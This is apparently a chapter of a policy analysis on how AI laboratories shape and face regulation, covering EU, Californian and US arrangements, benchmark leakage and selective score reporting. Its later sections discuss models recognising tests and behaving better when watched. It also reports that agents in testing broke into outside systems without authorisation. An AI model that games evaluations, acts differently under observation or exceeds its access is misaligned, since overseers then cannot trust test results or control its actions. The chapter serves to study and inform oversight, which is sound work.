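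The House of Commons Treasury Committee, frustrated by the HBOS delay, asked a group of barristers led by Andrew Green to examine the practice. Their 2016 review concluded that the law requires fairness but does not require every inquiry to circulate its draft. A witness who has already had a proper chance to answer a criticism at a hearing need not get another. If another round is necessary, the inquiry can limit it to the relevant passages and set a firm timetable. This seems right and is close to what the Court of Appeal told Maxwell in 1974.

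Nobody outside an inquiry can easily tell how often replies correct mistakes and how often they merely soften the criticism. The rules treat warning letters as confidential, and inquiries seldom publish their drafts. An inquiry could publish the main replies alongside its final findings and say which conclusions it had changed.

### What could each party change?

A former minister who read a draft chapter on Iraq in 2015 could not change the memos he had written in 2002, but he could dispute the draft's wording and take a long time to reply. A deadline removes most of the risk of delay, so there is a good case for letting people answer criticism before publication.

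A bank that studies the Fed's models this winter can still adjust its balance sheet before next September's cut-off date, so the cut-off protects only the test based on last September's balance sheet. To protect later tests, officials have to keep correcting the models as banks adapt, and having to consult on every important correction slows them down. A sensible compromise would be to let the Fed correct a model at once when it finds banks exploiting a flaw, and take comments afterwards.

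Boeing had the most influence because it could affect what the FAA knew. Critics such as Barr can read a published model and object if the Fed weakens it, but the FAA's certification engineers could not object to a redesign they had not heard of. Neither a deadline nor a cut-off date would have helped them. They needed representatives inside Boeing whose careers did not depend on the company, and enough time to ask what the software did at low speed.

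## How governments consult the AI laboratories they regulate

Governments that regulate AI laboratories depend on them for information, much as the FAA depended on Boeing. The laboratories own the models, employ many of the people who understand them best, and are often the first to learn when something goes wrong. The European Union, California and the White House have all given the laboratories a large part in writing the rules. The three differ much more in what officials can do to check whether a laboratory follows the rules.

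### Who wrote the European code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's summary, companies with the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which includes testing the models, reporting serious incidents and protecting against hackers. The Act left the details to a Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply, while others must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

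The Act let the Commission's AI Office invite model providers and national authorities to participate in drawing up the Code, while campaigners, academics and other businesses could "support the process". Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted the Code. About a thousand participants, who joined mostly through four working groups, could comment on three drafts, published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The chairs also held separate workshops for the model providers.

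Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the workshops gave big technology companies privileged access. It was sensible to consult providers, because often only they can say whether a proposed test is workable. But outside experts at the same workshops could have challenged the providers' answers immediately, and the theory of consulting rival experts suggests that such rebuttals are valuable.

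Because the Code is voluntary, the companies could also bargain by threatening not to sign it, which a campaign group could not do. This threat was weaker than a veto because the Act's duties would apply to the companies anyway, and the Commission could impose common rules if the Code failed.

Early drafts of the Code included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess. In a disputed change, the March 2025 draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues write that successive drafts weakened the Code until protections for human rights became optional.

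The final text, published in July 2025, about ten weeks late, is a little stricter. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they largely make that judgment themselves.

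It is hard to tell how much the providers influenced this change. The chairs may have had their own reasons for shortening the list. Discrimination often depends on how a customer uses a model, for instance to screen job applicants, and other parts of the Act cover such uses. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a charge of capture would require evidence that the companies pushed for the change and that it harmed the public.

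Companies complained about the Code as well. Meta refused to sign, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. Each side had a reason to complain about almost any text, so complaints from both don't show that the Code got the balance right.

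The Code also leaves companies to decide which of their judgments they need to explain. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, so it was unclear whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, in effect assuming that the model was capable. This was a cautious choice, and OpenAI partly disclosed it, but nothing required the company to identify it as a judgment that others might dispute.

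Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which a developer must make such judgments. Each company would then explain what it chose at each point and why. This seems a good use of consultation, because companies could still choose their methods but would no longer decide which choices outsiders see.

### California lets laboratories write the plan

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, gives laboratories even more freedom. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law lists topics the framework must cover, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but the developer decides which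 capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do if a model has them.

The company must then keep its own promises. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its framework, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. This makes a vague promise safer for the company than a precise one. A laboratory that stops outside testing after two weeks breaks the law if it promised three, but it can probably defend itself if it promised only "appropriate" testing.

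*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule may soon be useless, but waiting could leave the public exposed. The law therefore relies on the companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the supporting evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. The penalty for false statements should help, since the managers' advice in the model of the factory and the dust limit was so vague partly because they could lie without being punished.

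Verification is the weaker part of California's SB 53. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and the law protects certain employees who report dangers. But the law as passed gave state inspectors no right to enter a laboratory or test a model, and legislators had dropped an earlier plan for compulsory outside audits. The state can follow up an employee's tip, but without one it may never learn that a published claim is false.

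The penalty is also small for companies of this size. Suppose that skipping the last month of promised tests would earn a laboratory an extra $100 million. A single $1 million penalty would not deter it even if discovery were certain. Bad publicity and private lawsuits might, and the state could allege several violations, but those are uncertain. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a laboratory with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, so about a 7 per cent chance of the full fine would be enough to make the shortcut unprofitable.

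The Carnegie report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The later jobs of people involved in the report also illustrate how few specialists there are. One of its writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the laboratories' reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had studied how public health agencies keep their independence from industry, has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. They did the work before they moved, so their new jobs are no reason to dismiss the report. But a state that wants expert staff will have to recruit from the same small group as the companies, which can pay more.

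New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, so any weakness in California's version could spread.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump announced that six companies had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. (Later reports list SpaceX in place of xAI.) Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The companies made four commitments:

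- to adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended;
- to give their oversight staff enough power to prevent models from hacking or entering systems without permission;
- to have outsiders assess them;
- to have an independent committee of the board review internal reports on the controls.

The companies seem to have written these commitments themselves. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the industry's leaders had drafted a list of principles. The announcement included no penalty for breaking them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other.

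Rivals could be useful informants. OpenAI's engineers are better placed than most officials to notice that a claim by Anthropic makes no sense, and they have a commercial reason to point it out. But all six companies would presumably like the common standards to be affordable, so consulting six of them on how strict those standards should be provides little more independent advice than consulting one.

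The accord stood in for legislation, at least for now. Duball reported that Trump still opposed a federal law and that Congress was deadlocked. Other governments wanted something stronger. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a week earlier, leaders and ministers from 21 countries had joined the European Commission in calling for compulsory testing before release, with assessment by qualified outside experts. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not join the call.

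The September text set no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a schedule for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

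Asking each company to hire its own auditor repeats the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An AI auditor may have a more valuable reputation than a local pollution consultant, and more journalists will read the result. Even so, the task force could ask the six companies to pay into a common fund and then assign the auditors itself. This would require the companies' agreement but not a new law.

### Anthropic's draft bill

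A company can also hand legislators a complete bill. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

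That last provision would put the burden of proof on officials, who know less about the model than its developer. Evidence of an imminent catastrophe may also arrive too late. But a court hearing would protect a company from an official who blocked a harmless model out of panic or to help a competitor.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After the criticism, Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The leak thus partly served as a public comment period. A draft from people who understand the subject can save a legislator months. But opponents can correct it only if they can read it, so a legislator who receives one should publish it with the company's name on it.

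### How much influence do the companies have?

Three studies have tried to describe the industry's influence on AI policy more systematically. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts from academia, government and civil society about the United States. They counted how many interviews mentioned each way of influencing policy:

| Form of influence | Interviews |
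|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering debate towards some problems and away from others, or setting default standards | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying legislators | 13 |
| Academic capture: directing research or promoting particular researchers | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials get to know | 9 |

The high count for agenda-setting fits California's law and the White House accord, which both began with practices the companies had designed. When a government starts from a laboratory's own framework, officials may spend their time checking whether the laboratory followed it and never ask whether the framework measured the right thing.

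The counts show what well-informed people worry about, which isn't the same as what changes policy. Experts can easily see a lobbyist or a slogan but rarely see information a company withheld, so information management may matter more than its fourth place suggests. The interviews also lack the companies' side. Wei and colleagues think some industry participation is desirable, and they note that companies sometimes accuse others of capture when it suits them. Their proposed remedies include more technical expertise in government, non-industry research funding, and earlier access to policymaking for other groups.

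Birhane and colleagues used earlier research and media reports to draw up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. They tested the list on 25 articles, then applied it to 75 Reuters news stories, and found 249 instances across all 100. The most common categories were influence over public debate and avoidance of the law, which covers violations and contentious interpretations of privacy, copyright, labour and competition law. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

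This is a useful catalogue, but the figure of 249 doesn't measure how captured AI policy is, and Birhane and colleagues don't claim it does. News stories report conflict, so a search through them will find plenty of it. The definition is also broad enough to include a company breaking a privacy law, which doesn't necessarily mean the company has made the regulator serve its interests.

Tran and colleagues studied public comments on AI, which are records that companies and other groups wrote themselves. The comments came from 40 consultations by ten US federal agencies, and every consultation led to some government response. Of the 13,698 comments, the researchers excluded more than 10,000, mostly from individuals, because they were too short. They used an AI model to pick out citations from the remaining comments and compared the results with a set that people had marked by hand. Roughly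 four in five of the citations the model picked out were correct.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited nine or ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually speak for the same industries, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, so companies may leave the legal research to them.

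Citations are a poor measure of what a laboratory can offer, because its most valuable evidence is often an unpublished test result, which its comment can describe without citing anything and which nobody outside the laboratory can check. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 per cent of those citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. The study didn't examine whether the agencies followed anyone's advice.

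The three studies give good reason to think that companies influence which questions officials ask, but much less evidence about how far they change the answers. A study that followed requests through to the final text, as the study of EPA's toxic air rules did, would be more informative. The three drafts of the European code would be a good place to start.

### When the EU has to warn a laboratory

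The laboratories had a lot of influence over how Europe's rules were written, but the AI Act's enforcement powers are stronger than any in California or the White House accord. Articles 91 to 94 set out these powers and the companies' procedural rights. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules through the AI Office since 2 August 2026.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What the company learns first |
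|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The legal basis and purpose, what to supply and by when |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts | The legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request for access, and the deadline |
| 93 | Request corrective measures, including restricting or withdrawing a model | The grounds, normally with at least ten working days to respond |

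Under Article 94 of the EU's AI Act, AI companies have the right to respond because the article gives them the procedural rights in the EU's product safety law. If a case is too urgent for a hearing, the Commission can act at once, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and review the measure promptly. An inspector who finds explosive dust in a press hall should likewise act first and hear the company afterwards.

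The first three articles also let the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with the company before making a formal request. Under Article 92 the dialogue can cover the company's internal tests and safeguards. Under Article 93 it can become a negotiation, in which a company whose model poses a systemic risk offers to take particular precautions and the Commission can then make the offer binding and close the matter.

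The dialogue is optional. It makes sense when officials don't understand a document, because a conversation may save weeks of letters. It is riskier before a test, because the company learns from the questions what the office is worried about and may be able to adjust its model or filters within days. In that case the office could go straight to a formal request.

A formal request for access gives a company some warning of a test, because the European Commission's *Article 92* page states that the request must give its purpose and reasons. Article 92 doesn't require officials to hand over the test questions, so a company might learn that they are examining whether its model helps with cyberattacks without seeing what they will ask it. It also doesn't require a request or any notice when officials only want to try a model that is already on sale, which they could do from an ordinary customer's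 account.

Officials also need to keep their questions secret during the test. If they send questions to a model on the company's own computers, the company may be able to read them. They could avoid this by running a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, on computers the company does not control. According to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*, the Commission's draft rules for evaluations would let it demand weights and source code, and would allow safeguards to keep evaluations confidential.

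The Commission invited comments on those draft rules, which gave the laboratories a say in how officials would investigate them, as American employers had in OSHA's rule on warrants. The law firm CMS advised model providers to consider responding. Other groups could also comment, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, submitted *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026. Consulting companies about the general procedure did little harm, because it did not reveal to any laboratory when or how officials would test its model.

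Before the Commission fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow a reply. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of laws, companies should reply succinctly and in writing, by a deadline that the Commission sets. These rules are a good way to limit delays like those in British inquiries. Written replies also suit the subject, since most disputes will probably be about test results and documents. They would be less satisfactory if a case depended on whether an executive had lied.

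Articles 91 to 94 let officials demand records from a laboratory, but not arrive unannounced and copy the records themselves, as officials can in a dawn raid under European competition law. A company can be fined just for refusing an information request, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, or for supplying misleading information. The fine for misleading information is a deterrent only if somebody can find out that the records were incomplete.

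### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. It asked companies about their compliance with the Act, and put extra questions to those whose models pose systemic risks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision before that month as "very cooperative". Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and so saw supervision from their side. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build products on other companies' models, so it has sources of information besides the laboratories.

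Further requests followed two incidents in the summer. During testing, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

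People who spoke to Bloomberg said that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission itself said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

OpenAI and Anthropic hold most of the logs that show what the agents did in the summer. Advance notice can't change those events, but a written request gives the companies time to choose which logs to send. Hugging Face and the other victims have their own records and no reason to protect OpenAI or Anthropic, so those records would be a useful check on the companies' replies.

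The Commission may also lack the power to punish either company. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Legislators wrote that exemption before AI agents were breaking into other companies. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies that broadly. If it does not, the wording of the exemption will matter more than the laboratories' right to reply to a finding.

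Staffing is another limit. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement of the AI Act began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The FAA office that supervised Boeing's certification staff was somewhat larger and still missed the most important change to the aircraft. With 36 people, the EU unit will have to rely on the companies' own documents for most questions and save its independent tests for a few models.

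### Hungary's proposal

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI laboratories. Bede (2026) reported in *Tanács Zoltán* on 1 December that the Hungarian minister Zoltán Tanács had also called for an international agreement on developing AI safely. The proposal for safety teams had not become law by early December.

The frequent inspections of American coal mines are a partial precedent, but a team of officials based in the laboratory would go further. Its members could look at a training run or an incident log at any time, without first sending the company a letter that states their reasons and sets a deadline. The laboratory would know that inspectors were there but not what they would look at next, which is similar to announcing a patrol zone without revealing where in it the patrol will be.

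The team would also see dangers that arise before a model goes on sale, which matters because the summer's incidents occurred during testing. The EU might need to change the Act before it could compel a laboratory to admit inspectors at that stage. It might also need the consent of the United States government, because most of the leading laboratories are American.

Officials who share an office with the people they inspect could become more sympathetic to them, a danger James Kwak called cultural capture. The EU could rotate the teams between laboratories every year or so and pay them from its own budget. But each new team would need months to learn how the laboratory works and would rely on the laboratory's staff to explain it.

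## AI tests known in advance to companies and models

Officials would rely heavily on tests whether they worked inside an AI laboratory or wrote to it from Brussels. A test of an AI model is usually a set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. A benchmark is a test that many developers use to compare models. An AI laboratory can prepare for some tests much faster than the hypothetical factory could. How it can prepare depends on whether it learns only the date of a test or also the questions.

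### What a laboratory could change

A company that knows only the date of a test can tighten the filters that block dangerous requests beforehand and loosen them afterwards, much as Volkswagen's software did with its cars' pollution controls. It can also choose which version of a model to submit, since a company close to a release often has several. If it knows the questions, it can train the model on them. The times below are rough estimates.

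| What the laboratory changes | Time needed | What it must know | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters around the model | Minutes to days | The date | Test again later from an ordinary account |
| The version it submits | Days | The date, and preferably the kind of question | Compare the tested version with the released one |
| The data for the last stages of training | Weeks | The questions, or similar ones | Use new questions |
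| The data for the first and largest stage | Months | The questions | Look for memorised answers |

Stored training records, like the logs of the summer's incidents, are much harder to change. A laboratory could withhold some of them, but forging months of consistent logs would take a long time and involve many employees. Advance notice of a request for these records therefore does less harm, as long as the laboratory is required to preserve them.

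Training on test questions can also leave traces in the model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such traces in four base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and copied a spelling mistake from the original.

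The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2, the best of the four, to 68.6, the worst. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted scores understate ability, because ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. They also don't prove cheating, since popular tests are widely available online and a company can collect the answers by accident. But DeepSeek's small loss suggests a company can keep most of them out of its training data.

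Hiding a test's marking scheme from a model doesn't help once the scheme is in the training data. Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on computer tasks using marking rules hidden from them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor. Some of these may be good guesses. On a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, the model listed the vocal ranges used in the marking scheme, though a music textbook might also contain them. Guessing is a weaker explanation for an earlier result by Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and found that the model they tested still followed the old rule.

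### A mathematics test that OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, which the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI funded it, but Epoch needed the company's permission to disclose this and did not get it until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI owned the 300 main problems and had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was setting aside. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in a discussion of the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the company had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the material.

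In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved 25 per cent of the problems. The released version scored lower when Epoch tested it in April 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*. There are simpler explanations for the gap than OpenAI having used the solutions. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* noted that Epoch had used a larger set of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public o3 "is a different model" and ran with less computing power. The December score was therefore a poor guide to the product customers received, even if nobody had misused the solutions.

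Epoch AI can now compare a model's results on FrontierMath problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on problems Epoch held back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42 per cent of those held back. On Tier 4, the hardest problems, it solved 25 per cent and 55 per cent respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in an earlier test, five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were ones OpenAI had not seen.

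These results make it unlikely that the models had memorised the solutions. They can't rule out a smaller advantage, because Epoch held back only 53 solutions in the main set, and luck alone could produce a gap of about 15 points. An oversight body that wants to detect modest gaming needs to hold back far more questions.

Secrecy may also have let errors persist, because mistakes last longer when few people may read the questions. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 problems, 42 per cent of the total, in June 2026. Showing the questions to a laboratory would help only partly, because it has little reason to report an error that raises its score.

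### Publishing the best of 27

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several variants of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

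Choosing the best of many scores exploits luck, even when the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly notes that the margins of error overlapped, but a company that can publish the higher score benefits from this kind of error. If each score has a margin of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies will on average be about 20 points too high.

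LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, also argued that this luck fades as new users vote. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. The study's simulations produced larger figures, but LMArena pointed out that those figures depended largely on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen.

New votes do not correct the ranking of a variant that appeals to voters but is no better at other work. In April 2025 a version of Meta's Maverick model "optimized for conversationality" reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard, according to a report reposted by Nexa, while the public got a different version. Private tests also give companies users' questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues replaced 70 per cent of a model's training examples with Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9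 per cent, with little benefit elsewhere. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the live leaderboard.

Arena's April rules (2026) deal with some of this. A score from private testing stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. A company that wants a ranking before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Companies may still test several variants and get the results privately, although Singh and colleagues had urged Arena to publish every score. An official evaluator should at least publish the number of attempts, so that readers know whether a score came from a first try or was the best of 27.

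### Hassabis's plan for secret tests later

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test the most capable models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms fund and a federal agency oversees. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggested that laboratories at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives.

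The first tests "would be developed in consultation with Frontier Labs", meaning the developers of the most capable models. Eventually the body would write its own secret tests "to prevent overfitting", which here means that a model does well on familiar questions without having the wider ability those questions are supposed to measure. The body would replace outdated tests regularly, perhaps every quarter.

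The Tech Trenches newsletter article *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* objects that the laboratories would fund their examiner and help write its first exam, while the secret tests have no start date. It also doubts that FINRA is a good model. Law professor Andrew Tuch found that FINRA disciplined only 18 investment bankers from 2008 to 2013, none for advising on a public merger or a registered share or bond offering.

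The best reply is that many of the experts in testing these models work at the companies that build them. A new body working alone might write tests that are easy to pass for the wrong reasons or fail to bring out what a model can do. The newsletter answers that the body should hire those engineers with public money. That is a good long-term plan, but the body would have the same trouble recruiting them as California, and it would need usable tests in the meantime.

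An oversight body can consult laboratories without showing them its current test questions. Laboratories could advise on which dangers to test for and how to get a model to perform at its best, and they could criticise old questions after the body had retired them. The body could write some secret questions from the start, with outside scientists if necessary. Epoch held back some solutions even on a test that OpenAI owned. Hassabis's sequence would be much easier to defend if it included these secret questions and a fixed date for full independence. The industry funding would still need protection, for instance through a compulsory fee that no company could reduce after a bad result.

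The other leading laboratories wanted different institutions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei favoured a federal agency that could block a release immediately, while OpenAI's Sam Altman favoured an international forum led by the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have his proposed body running before the end of 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering something similar. The White House accord that followed in September promised outside assessment but set no common tests.

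### When the model recognises the test

An AI model, unlike a chimney under inspection, can often detect that it is being tested. The model is therefore a second overseen party, and its behaviour may change during a test even if the company has been completely honest.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would have rated the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each company's newest model in the study did better than its older ones. Companies have since released stronger models, which can probably do better.

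But Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, describe the evidence on behaviour as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that saying they were being tested had little effect on what openly available reasoning models did. Other experiments found that such reasoning made models refuse more requests or take fewer covert actions. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes misbehaved more when the company suppressed its tendency to recognise tests.

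A model may detect a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues could distinguish tests from ordinary conversations using the internal activity of all six models they examined, yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had detected a test. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that models adjusted their behaviour according to who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but answers to AI laboratory employees tended to be more cautious. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, said in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that newer models no longer reveal this in their written reasoning.

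To see how much recognition could matter, suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real cases but in only 2 per cent of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the evaluator will measure

*0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 per cent,*

which is barely a third of the true rate. If recognition makes no difference to behaviour, the evaluator will measure the full 10 per cent. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth for a given model and test. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model mentioned being tested so often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls such awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

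When a model can tell it is being tested, good results are least reliable on tests of how it chooses to behave. A bad result usually deserves more weight, like an employer's admission against its own interest, although a model may also misbehave because it has realised that a simulation has no real victims. Tests of ability are less affected, since recognising a test doesn't enable a model to solve problems beyond its ability. It could still do badly on purpose or exploit a flaw in the test.

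Test details shared with a company can also reach its models through training data. Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on documents describing how evaluations work, and the models then scored as safer without mentioning a test. An evaluator who gives a company a detailed test plan should therefore require the company to keep it out of training data, even if everyone is acting in good faith.

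Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt replied that samples of ordinary use cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Both points are sound, so an evaluator should use tests to look for future dangers and records of real use to check whether the tests are realistic. Embedded access could make those records easier to get.

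### Asking a model about its own rules

Anthropic also asks its models to comment on the rules that bind them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Anthropic later showed four models the full text 25 times each and asked whether they endorsed it and what they would change. A summary by hugobowne, also called *Claude's Constitution*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview endorsed it in all 25 answers, while Sonnet 4.6 did so explicitly in 48 per cent and Haiku 4.5 in 16 per cent. Because Anthropic uses the document in training, endorsement may show only that the training worked. It is weak evidence that the rules are good or that the model will follow them. Criticism is more useful, because a person can check whether two rules conflict or a passage is unclear, whatever caused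 the model to point it out. The post *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes that Anthropic always ask the latest Claude Opus about changes and say publicly when it overrides the answer. Outsiders could then see which objections Anthropic had rejected, and people would still make the decision.

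## Outside evaluators working inside AI laboratories

Outside evaluators usually get an AI model when the laboratory has almost finished it. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, thinks tests at this stage miss too much. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A laboratory may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Many risks depend on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which evaluators can't learn by questioning the model. The finished model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

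The older arrangements also gave the laboratory control over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The contract terms and anything the testers discovered with an unreleased model were OpenAI's confidential information. Several testers did publish their work, but readers could not tell what OpenAI had removed.

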